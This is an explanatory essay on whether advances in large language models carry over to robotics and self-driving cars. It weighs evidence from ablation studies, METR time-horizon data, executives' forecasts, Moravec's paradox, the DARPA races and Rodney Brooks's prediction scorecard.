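# Whether progress in large language models carries over to robotics and self-driving

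## What is being claimed, and what would count as transfer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train these models on a large part of everything people have written, and since about 2020 the models have gone from producing passable paragraphs to writing working software and holding long technical conversations. Programs that draw pictures from written descriptions improved over the same years. Progress seemed slower in robotics, the building of machines that sense their surroundings and move in them, and in self-driving cars, which are robots in this sense. At least a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* reported that no robot could go into a kitchen, find the ingredients for a dinner, cook it and set the table, as a child can.

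People disagree about what this contrast shows. The *narrow view* is that advances in language models and image generation do little for robotics, self-driving and other applied AI. The *transfer view* is that they substantially speed up progress in those fields. Both claims are vaguer than they look, because progress can carry over in several ways, and distinguishing those ways requires a rough idea of how the systems work.

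### How the systems work

Training a language model begins with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "run" or "ing". The roboticist Rodney Brooks puts the number of tokens for English at roughly 50,000 in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model), passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the changeable numbers in its layers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text, where xₜ is the token at position t. Developers could use so much of the web because nobody has to label the text; the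 next token is already in it.

That long first stage is *pretraining*. In *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage that follows, developers keep adjusting the same weights with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images as well. An additional network, the vision encoder, converts a picture into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the text. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, described a VLM as a language model with a small artificial visual cortex grafted on, in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, September 2025). Everyday usage has blurred the distinction between LLMs and VLMs. The essay *Robot-Use Agents*, for example, calls agents like Anthropic's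 Claude "LLMs", while noting that they now handle more than language.

Many image generators use a different procedure, *diffusion*. In training, a program mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε according to xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, where aₜ runs from nearly 1 (almost all picture) down to nearly 0 (almost all noise). A network receives the mixture and a caption and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps until it has a picture that fits the caption.

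A robot controller has to produce a different kind of output, signals to motors. It reads the sensors, sends the signals, reads the sensors again to find out what changed, and repeats. Take an arm with seven joints and a gripper. At every update the controller must supply eight numbers, which might be target positions or motor torques, and at 50 updates a second that makes 400 numbers a second. Each number has to suit the state of the arm at that moment, so it must also arrive on time. Patel put the response time of Physical Intelligence's model at about 100 milliseconds. At 50 updates a second, each pass through such a network would have to produce at least five successive movements. Levine's team attached a separate module, an "action expert", to its VLM because movements are continuous, come at high frequency and do not have the format of text. A VLM trained further on robot data to output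 movements is called a *vision-language-action model* (VLA).

### The case for the narrow view

Models for text and images had two advantages that machines in the physical world mostly lack, the first of which is abundant training data. Roboticist Ken Goldberg told the trade publication The Robot Report that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text developers use to train language models, and that nobody has anywhere near that much data for robots.

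The other advantage is tolerance of error. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, guesses that in many domains their answers might be 80% correct and 20% absurd. Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, accepts that this is fine for programmers, who test each suggestion. Nobody checks each of a car's steering commands in this way before the car carries it out. In December 2022, Marcus predicted that GPT-4, then unreleased, would not by itself drive a car reliably or guide a robot with much versatility. Three years later, he judged that nearly all the predictions he made that day still held for newer models.

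Brooks has a more specific objection. He grants that machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but argues that in each case engineers already knew which signal to feed the learning system, because people had spent generations working out how to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing. He thinks dexterity depends on touch, for which no comparable technology exists. If he is right, more video of human hands will not help robots much, because video does not record touch.

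*The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, makes a more general form of the argument. It treats passing the bar exam, summarising a document and writing a short program as the same achievement repeated, because all three are short tasks that need no background and no revision. In its analogy, a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments has done something remarkable, but nobody would expect that player to win the Tour de France next. The analogy is a good warning against counting benchmarks, but it does not settle much about robots, because it depends on language and robotics skills being as separate as tennis and cycling, which is the point in dispute.

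Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, worked the sceptical case out at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many participants expect very capable AI soon. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in this post a system that matches people in how few examples it needs, how reliably it performs, how well it adapts to new situations and how original its ideas are. Bouchard puts the chance of such a system within seven years well below 0.1%. The argument runs roughly as follows:

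- Benchmarks overstate ability, since their makers choose tasks that language models can do and that software can grade. Practical work is a better test, and there the gains looked small or negative.
- Making the models larger will not repair this, because the returns are shrinking while data and money for further growth run short.
- Tasks that require action are worse placed still. Developers had millions of books for text and have no data set of similar size for acting. Learning by trial and error alone worked for the board game Go but failed in the video game StarCraft, where a player has far more possible actions.
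- Earlier forecasts about driverless cars, and about radiology, failed.

The third step matters most for robotics, although Bouchard is mainly discussing software agents that operate a computer. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a shorter list of similar reasons, discusses robots more directly and calls progress on robotics problems such as autonomous driving "dismal". Some of the other evidence is dated, because the findings about coding assistants and agents concern models from 2025 or earlier. The conclusion about AGI is also a different claim from the narrow view. A model could meet none of Bouchard's four conditions and still save roboticists years of work, just as a machine can take over a job while learning it far less efficiently than a person would.

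### The case for the transfer view

Levine's central claim is that pretrained models give robots *prior knowledge*. His example is a sign that warns of a slippery floor. A current language or vision-language model can make a reasonable guess about what happens to someone who walks there, which no autonomous car of 2009 could do. A robot with this knowledge does not have to experience every accident to learn to avoid it. Prior knowledge could also narrow the data gap. If web text and images already supply the names, looks and uses of objects, robot data has to supply only the rest, chiefly how to move. Levine acknowledges that nobody knows how much that is.

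He adds that a model trained on varied enough behaviour can recombine what it has learned. For example, a language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, which people use almost only to show how single words are pronounced. In Physical Intelligence's laundry tests, a robot accidentally picked up two shirts, began folding one, and put the other back in the bin, which surprised the staff. This anecdote comes from the company that built the robot. In a similar case, the robot stood a fallen shopping bag upright, but Levine concedes that someone had probably done the same at some point during data collection.

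Levine largely reverses the sceptics' argument about tolerance of error. A badly folded shirt is easy to notice and fold again, while someone who reads a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. He accepts that driving is different, because a mistake can do serious harm before anyone corrects it. So tolerance of error probably differs more among physical tasks than between physical tasks and text. His median estimate for when a robot will be able to run a household on its own is 2030.

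Both he and Brooks have money at stake. Physical Intelligence sells the idea that one model can control many robots, and Brooks's company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who wanted humanoids instead.

### Four routes

*Method transfer* happens when researchers reuse an architecture or training recipe from text or images on other data, to train a new model that starts with none of the old one's knowledge. For example, image generators produce pixels with diffusion, and Physical Intelligence's action expert produces movements with diffusion and flow matching, a closely related technique. Karol Hausman, another of the company's founders, made the broad version of the claim in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview by the venture investor Sequoia Capital. He said that one general-purpose learning algorithm works for robots, vision, language and sound.

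In *weight transfer*, training for the new task starts from the already trained model. Physical Intelligence took Gemma, a model whose weights Google had published, added the action expert and continued training on robot data. Google had taken a similar step with RT-2 in 2023. Patel found it striking that robotics and language research now shared weights as well as techniques.

In *direct control*, a general-purpose model receives the robot's state and chooses its movements, without a separately trained action model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving several language models control of a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid, a real four-legged robot and other bodies, through commands that ranged from motor signals to high-level instructions. "The model controls the robot" can therefore describe very different amounts of work. In Google's earlier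 SayCan system, a language model picked from a list of behaviours that the robot could already perform. Asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, it rated "find a water bottle" above "find an apple". This is planning rather than direct control as defined here, because other software produced the movements.

In *engineering transfer*, a language model writes the code, simulations or training runs that people use to build a robot. The model need not be part of the finished robot. In August 2025, Ilie, Freeman and Troy of Anthropic had two teams of colleagues without robotics expertise work on an off-the-shelf robot dog. The team with access to Claude got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet. Claude could not do the tasks on its own at that time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

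The line between engineering transfer and direct control is blurry. A language model may write a program that moves a robot arm. This is engineering transfer if engineers check the program and install it, but the model is in effect the controller if it keeps rewriting the program while the arm works.

### Why the two views are not exact opposites

Several of the people above accept one of these routes and reject another. Goldberg stresses how little data exists for training robots, yet his group helped to build a system in which language models write robot-control code. *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body* reports that, on some manipulation tasks, this system beat models trained to control the robot's movements directly. Marcus's prediction ruled out direct control by GPT-4 without external aids, but left open whether a VLM might be a good starting point for something else. Brooks thinks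 today's training will not produce dexterous humanoids, but he writes that people have come to expect human-level city driving from robotaxis.

The same split can appear within a single project. When Anthropic repeated its robot-dog test with a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, the model was at least ten times faster than a human team on every step the team had completed, according to the financial news site Benzinga. It still had trouble guiding a beach ball back to the start. These results are strong evidence of transfer for someone interested in the cost of programming robots, but weak evidence for someone interested in precise movement.

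An advance can be both a breakthrough and narrow, because "breakthrough" describes its size and "narrow" describes its reach. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, but programmers later built good chess programs that had very little of it. Those programs were a real but narrow advance. Whether language models resemble them depends on how the progress would carry over and whether the target is robotics or self-driving.

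### Capability and deployment

Whether a capability transfers is also a separate question from how fast it is deployed. Bouchard treats economically useful work as the most robust test of ability, which is a reasonable guard against benchmarks that overstate it. But adoption also depends on price, hardware, insurance, law and how long buyers take to change their routines. Even language models had a gap between ability and use. Patel estimated in September 2025 that AI companies earned 20 to 30 billion dollars a year, about a thousandth of what the world spends on knowledge work. Levine explained that the models did well only within a limited but growing range of tasks. Robots can also be limited by their bodies. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, joked to Scientific American that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck".

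Robots can also be widely deployed without any transfer from language models. Factories have used computer-controlled arms for about sixty years, nearly all of that time without a language model. A count of working robots is therefore weak evidence for or against either view unless one also knows what the robots can do and where the ability came from. Similarly, Levine's claim about prior knowledge could be right even if his date of 2030 is off by a decade because robots lack reliable hands or willing buyers.

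## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Many of the facts people cite in this dispute would be about equally likely whichever view were right. An observation supports one view over the other only to the extent that it was more probable under that view. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds after the observation = odds before it × P(observation | transfer view) / P(observation | narrow view)

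Here is an example with invented probabilities. Someone starts with even odds between the two views. A laboratory then replaces the general model in its robot with one released a year later, changes nothing else, and finds that the robot completes clearly more tasks. If that result had a probability of 0.8 under the transfer view and 0.2 under the narrow view, the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of the transfer view, or 80%. A slow rollout of self-driving taxis would be weaker evidence, because permits, insurance and the supply of vehicles could hold the taxis back under either view. If the slow rollout had a probability of 0.7 under the transfer view and 0.8 under the narrow view, even odds would move only to 7 to 8, or about 47% for the transfer view.

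The factors by which several observations shift the odds can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent. Five papers that use the same simulator and the same base model are not independent, so counting each as a factor of four, for a total of 1,024, would overstate the evidence.

### Matched ablation

An ablation experiment removes one ingredient of a system to measure what it contributed. To test the contribution of pretraining on web text and images, researchers take two copies of the same network, one starting with the weights of a VLM and the other with random weights. They train both on the same robot data and compare them on the same tasks.

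The *transfer gain* is the difference between the copies. One measure of it is the difference in success rate after training on the same amount of robot data. The other is the difference in how much robot data each copy needs to reach a fixed success rate. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) used a measure like the second for language models. It calculated how much data a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same error as a pretrained one, and found that pretraining in effect multiplies the data available for fine-tuning.

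The two measures can give very different impressions of how much pretraining helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pretrained copy reaches 90% success after 50 hours of robot data and the other copy needs 500 hours. Pretraining has then cut the data needed by a factor of ten. But if both copies reach 95% after 1,000 hours, comparing their success rates at that point shows no benefit. Robot data is scarce and expensive, so the saving in data is usually closer to what the two sides disagree about.

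*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a careful version of this experiment in simulation. Both copies received one camera image and the instruction, had the same training on robot data, and faced the same tasks. The researchers withheld the positions of the robot's joints and its past movements so that any difference would come mainly from the VLM. On one set of ten long tabletop tasks, the success rate was 66.6% without pretraining and 92.4% with it, a transfer gain of 25.8 percentage points.

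Under the narrow view, the gain should be small, or should disappear once the robot data reaches a realistic size. Under the transfer view, it should be large and should hold up on real robots. A formula from *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) helps to state the disagreement more exactly:

error = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no amount of data removes. Researchers fit the constants A, α and β to the results. As p grows, the term A · p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the *transfer gap*. If G is large for robot movement, most of the improvement must come from robot data even with unlimited web text, which is roughly the narrow view. The researchers fitted the formula to a language model and acknowledge that a different formula might predict better, so the same curve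 may not describe robots.

A large gain in a matched ablation is good evidence of weight transfer, with some qualifications:

- Both copies usually have an architecture that came from language modelling. The experiment therefore leaves out method transfer, and can understate how much robotics owes to language models.
- The copy without pretraining may be a weak opponent. Lin and colleagues used a VLM with about four billion weights, and a smaller network designed for modest amounts of robot data might do better than a large one that starts from random numbers.
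- "Pretraining" does not always mean web data. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, count models pretrained on simulations and on recordings of real robots among the current approaches. Gains from those sources are no evidence that progress in language carried over.

### The generation test

The transfer view is a claim about the rate of progress, so an ablation cannot fully test it. Web pretraining might give robots a large one-off benefit that does not grow as language models improve. Researchers can check this by putting successive general models behind the same *control interface*, the set of commands through which a model acts on a robot, and comparing the results. Under the transfer view, newer and more capable models should get higher robot scores. Under the narrow view, robot scores should stay roughly flat while scores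 on text and images rise.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test for weight transfer. They gave nine openly available VLMs the same small add-on, which converts a model's output into a short series of movements and increases its number of weights by less than 1%. They also kept image size and training settings the same for every model. In their simulations, VLM pretraining helped, but a model's general ability poorly predicted its success with the robot.

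Neither view, in its simple form, predicts that combination. It would mean that a VLM is a useful starting point, but much of what developers improve from one VLM to the next is not what a robot needs. But most of these models had between one and ten billion weights, probably far fewer than the largest commercial systems. The researchers also reported each model's best result across several saved versions and ways of executing the movements, which can favour models whose results vary a lot.

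Researchers can use direct control to run a version of the test on the strongest commercial models, but the results are harder to interpret. The models' developers do not publish the full training data. A newer model may have trained on robot recordings or on the benchmark tasks themselves, in which case its improvement need not come from progress in language. The interface can also change unintentionally. A newer model has an easier job if it gets a sharper camera image, more time to respond, or a ready-made command for grasping. For the same reason, scores from opposite ends of the range of commands that Berman and colleagues tried are not comparable.

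Such doubts weaken the evidence. In the invented example in which a newer model improved the robot, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model had trained on undisclosed robot data, and that such training would make improvement 90% likely under either view. The probability of improvement is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 under the transfer view, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 under the narrow view. The result now moves even odds to only about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the transfer view, instead of 4 to 1. Researchers can recover some of the lost strength by writing new tasks after the models' release and keeping them private.

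### Unseen places, tasks and bodies

A robot that performs well where it trained may have learned only that setting. Rivière and Denain found that developers rarely demonstrate that their robots work elsewhere, and advise readers not to assume they do unless a test shows it. In one of their examples, a Physical Intelligence robot unlocks a door with a key. It turns the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests to them that it trained on that particular lock.

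Their report defines tasks in a way that rules this out. A robot that inserts keys must handle keys and locks it has not encountered before. One that assembles furniture must not have trained on that model of furniture, and one that cooks should learn a new simple recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations.

The transfer view predicts more success with some kinds of novelty than with others. Levine's argument about prior knowledge implies large gains with new objects and instructions, and perhaps much smaller ones with a new *embodiment*, meaning a different robot body with its own joints, sensors and hands. A stronger form of the transfer view would also predict that a general model can control an unfamiliar body from a description in its prompt. The narrow view predicts that performance will fall sharply whenever a robot is outside the conditions its robot data covers, with or without web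 pretraining.

Success in unseen places does not by itself show where the ability came from. Physical Intelligence reported that one of its models could tidy homes it had not seen, but the model had trained on data from about 104 other homes, which could explain some or all of the result. The best design combines this test with a matched ablation. If pretraining raised success from 80% to 85% in familiar kitchens and from 20% to 60% in unfamiliar ones (again invented figures), the gain would grow from 5 points to 40, as the argument about prior knowledge predicts.

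Results should also be separated by type of task. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. If a general model can guide a wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building, that is real evidence of transfer to navigation, but little evidence of transfer to handling objects.

### Rates of progress across fields

One could also compare how fast different fields improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, does this with the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time. METR first measured it on software and research tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields, including self-driving, mostly with published benchmark scores.

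For most benchmarks the method is to fit a curve to the scores. If a task takes a person time t and the system's horizon is h, the chance of success is approximately

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With c = 0 and t = h, this gives one half. When only an overall score was available, METR assumed β = 0.6, its average on the software tasks, and solved for h. At that value, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

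Driving needed a different method, so METR used figures from a website where Tesla owners record how far their cars travel between disengagements, the points at which the driver has to take over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two kinds of road equally. If disengagements occur at a constant average rate, with a mean of k minutes between them, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to one half at t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averaged 150 minutes between disengagements would have a horizon of about 104 minutes.

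In mathematics, science questions and software, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Over three years, doubling every 20 months multiplies the horizon by about 3.5, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 512.

This shows that fields can improve at very different speeds, which seems to support the narrow view but is also compatible with the transfer view. The transfer view predicts that progress in driving or robotics speeds up once developers there adopt methods or models from language and image research. A single growth rate for Tesla can't test that prediction, because the test requires rates from before and after the change, and preferably a similar group that did not make the change.

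Low ability also doesn't imply slow improvement. On tests where a model operates a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they grew at a similar rate. In its regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

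METR calls its individual estimates noisy. Benchmarks are usually easier than real work, and researchers may create them mainly in fields where they expect quick progress. The driving figure is also limited, because owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, and Waymo, which METR thinks is probably far ahead of Tesla, does not publish the necessary data. The figure also depends on the mix of roads. The FSD Community Tracker defines a critical disengagement as one that involves safety, such as avoiding an accident or running a red light. Fortune (2025) reported that on city streets alone, the tracker's distance per critical disengagement had risen from 21 miles to only 40.

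METR's tracker has no newer cross-field comparison and still refers readers to the 2025 one, but there are partial updates for software and Tesla, the two ends of that comparison. For software, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, though METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For Tesla, Roth reanalysed the volunteers' data up to June 2026 in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* and estimated that the distance between critical disengagements doubles every 0.97 years.

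Roth estimates faster progress in self-driving than METR does, but the estimate is weak evidence that progress has sped up. It rests on six data points, and the weighting gives the newest about half the influence. The newest point is an average over version 14 of Tesla's software, and the point before it also comes from version 14. By 2032, Roth's 90% prediction interval spans roughly a factor of 100.

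Even if progress in robotics clearly accelerated, the cause might not be anything carried over from language models. Cheaper and faster chips help every field that trains neural networks. Investors who saw ChatGPT succeed may also have put more money into robotics, in which case language models would have sped up the field without any method, weights or model carrying over. Comparisons of growth rates are therefore most useful alongside ablations, which can test a system with and without the component taken from language models, using the same budget and hardware.

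### Unitree's threshold

Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, says robotics will reach its "ChatGPT moment" when robots can complete 80% of tasks through voice commands in 80% of unfamiliar environments (CGTN, *Unitree Robotics founder*, 2026). He set this target in November 2025. The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'* adds his condition that the robot has had no training for the particular scene. Three months before setting the target, he described an easier test, in which a humanoid hands a bottle of water to someone in a crowd, in a place it does not know (Liu and Qiao, *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*, 2025).

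The later version is better than most such milestones because a robot could clearly fail it. It still needs a list of tasks, a way to choose the places, and rules about time limits and human help. A robot that barely met the target and did nothing useful in the remaining places would complete 64% of all tasks. Sample size also matters, because success in 16 of 20 homes would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

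Wang's forecast has changed several times. In August 2025 he expected the breakthrough within one to five years, and in April 2026 within two to three. That August he said it would take two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026: *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). He also admitted that Unitree's robots needed retraining for every new task. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he shortened the estimate to one or two years (TechRadar: *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*). In little more than a year, the far end of his range had moved from 2030 to 2036 and then to 2028. At another event, he gave a range of one to three years (Global Times: *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027*).

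He has an obvious commercial interest. Unitree raised $900 million when it listed in Shanghai in August 2026, and its shares rose 460% on the first day. Better general models would make its robots more useful even if another company built the models. But he gave his most cautious forecast the day after that rise, and Unitree later warned investors that the humanoid industry was at an early stage of commercialisation. His forecasts are some evidence of how an informed manufacturer sees the field, but they have shifted, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

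A robot could also pass the threshold without settling the dispute, for example if its maker had collected enormous amounts of robot data. Wang's newest forecast is more informative because he suggested that a GPT-7 released in 2027 might solve the problem directly. Under the narrow view, a general model would be very unlikely to meet the 80% target on robots and in homes that were new to it, without undisclosed robot training. Failure would count mainly against direct control, since the same model might still be a good starting point for a VLA.

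## Does the history of AI show slow and separate progress?

The historical argument for the narrow view has two parts. The first is that reasoning programs often improved quickly while machines that move improved slowly, and success with the programs did little for the machines. The second is that people who expected otherwise were wrong so often that the next such forecast deserves little trust. Most of the events behind both parts did happen, but it is less clear what they imply about robots today, because many of them date from before researchers had a common method for text, images and movement.

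### Moravec's paradox

The first industrial robots sensed almost nothing. Unimate, a mechanical arm, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961 and handled hot metal castings by repeating stored positions. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot called Shakey. It had a camera and a program that could plan how to push blocks from room to room, but it was slow and worked only in rooms simplified for it.

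Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People now call this observation Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) concludes from the field's history that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". By 1965, computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, and the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that could play chess with the world's top 100 players, but a machine that found and moved ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable.

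His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so the brain is far better organised for the older skills. He estimated that average computers of 1991 were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem proving, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

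Moravec expected this gap to close. Machine calculation had improved about a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a millionfold deficit would close in forty years, around 2031. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. In his account, reasoning and robotics both depend on computing power, but robotics needs much more of it.

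Moravec's own forecasts are a partial test of that account. He expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, with computers that performed a billion operations a second, and thought that some would clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. Desktop computers reached roughly that speed around 2000, but the robots he expected did not appear. Either they needed more computing power than he had estimated, or they needed something else as well. Moravec had assumed that programmers would write new and very complex software for each job, so a practical way for robots to learn skills from data may have been part of what was missing.

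### Driverless cars

Early demonstrations of driverless vehicles improved quickly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held three races for them (DARPA, 2014). In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile desert course, and the best travelled 7.5 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles an hour. The 2007 race took place in a staged city, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and avoid other moving cars, and six of 11 finished. Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, crossed the line first, after just over four hours according to DARPA.

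Driverless cars went from covering 7.5 miles to driving a city course in under four years, which does not look slow. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) suggested that cars might soon do without drivers, as carriages had once come to do without horses.

A rough calculation shows why that did not happen soon. Suppose run-ending failures occur at a constant average rate of one every d miles. The chance of finishing a 132-mile course is then e^(−132/d). Five of the 23 finalists, or about 22%, finished in 2005, which gives a d of about 87 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. Getting from 87 miles to 500,000 takes between 12 and 13 doublings. That would take more than 12 years at one doubling a year, or about 21 years at one every 20 months, the rate METR estimated for Tesla's system. These timescales are imprecise because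 a breakdown in the desert is not the same as a crash, and the finalists were not equally good. But a system can improve at a steady exponential rate for a decade or more before anyone can safely remove the driver.

Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012, and now takes Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco. He thinks that a research idea typically takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that even software then takes twenty years or more to spread widely, and that hardware takes longer.

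Company executives promised much faster results. In August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021, but it missed that target (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In February 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told an investor's podcast that a Tesla would be able to complete whole journeys without intervention that year, and said this was "not a question mark" (Fortune, 2019). Two months later, he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 (Inverse, *Tesla Autonomy Day*).

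Musk said regulators might delay the rollout of self-driving after the technology was ready, but the technology itself was also late. Brooks argues in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that how often humans have to intervene will decide whether driverless taxis can make a profit, and by this measure Tesla was still far from its goal. In a January 2025 scorecard, Brooks counted eleven years in a row in which Musk had promised full self-driving for the next year.

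Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and Brooks scored all of them as failures. His strict definition of self-driving excludes Waymo's cars because they can get advice from remote staff. Under a looser definition, some of the predictions would have come true, but late.

### "ChatGPT moments"

People now make similar promises about robotics. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner. In January 2026 he said it had arrived. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train robot models, so it benefits when people expect a breakthrough. Huang would probably make such announcements whether the transfer view or the narrow view was correct, so they are weak evidence for either.

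Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Brooks notes that less than two weeks before Huang's second announcement, the Wall Street Journal quoted several leaders of humanoid-robot companies who wanted to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's famously unsuccessful hand-held computer. In August 2026, seven months after the moment had supposedly arrived, Unitree's Wang still thought it was at least two years away.

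### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has a better record than the executives. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. His latest yearly scorecard appeared in January 2026. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, followed in July with an extra round of scoring, because few dated predictions remained. He scored seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 ahead of time, which left 19 open. Some of the most relevant ones are:

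| Event | Date predicted in 2018 | Brooks's latest assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi without a driver in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looked like this by the end of 2024, but humans assist the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Prediction correct, scored early |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Not before 2026 | No demonstration yet |
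| Robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Prediction correct, scored early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Very slow progress with jointed hands, much better suction grippers |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |

Brooks's forecasting record is good evidence that public expectations ran ahead of events, but weaker evidence about how fast the technology improved. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event never happens, so a forecaster who expected delays everywhere would score well. Brooks also grades his own predictions, and some of the grades depend on definitions. For example, the first driverless taxi service appeared to arrive eight years before the earliest date he gave.

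Several rows also concern deployment rather than ability. For example, Waymo would have to expand to five times as many cities during 2027 to prove Brooks wrong about the 50 cities. Deployment is sometimes faster than he expects. He admits that SpaceX's Falcon 9 surprised him. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

Brooks's assessment of robot hands is more relevant to the dispute, because it concerns ability and dates from a period when robotics researchers already had modern learning methods. He writes that these methods have failed to speed up progress in robot hands, and he expects deployed robots to remain far less dexterous than humans beyond 2036. But he allows that their dexterity may improve markedly by 2036, which would be compatible with a good deal of transfer from language models.

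In the last row of the table, Brooks counts language models as something beyond deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, even though he explains that developers build language models on such networks. If language models are a continuation of deep learning, researchers carried an existing method from images into language rather than moving on to a new one, as the prediction implied they would.

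### How methods spread after 2012

Before 2012, researchers in different branches of AI mostly used different tools. Computer-vision programs relied on hand-designed detectors for edges and textures, while translation programs relied on large tables of matching phrases, so a better phrase table did not improve image recognition.

In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Speech researchers were adopting similar networks around the same time. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks. That same year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining deep networks with a search through possible moves.

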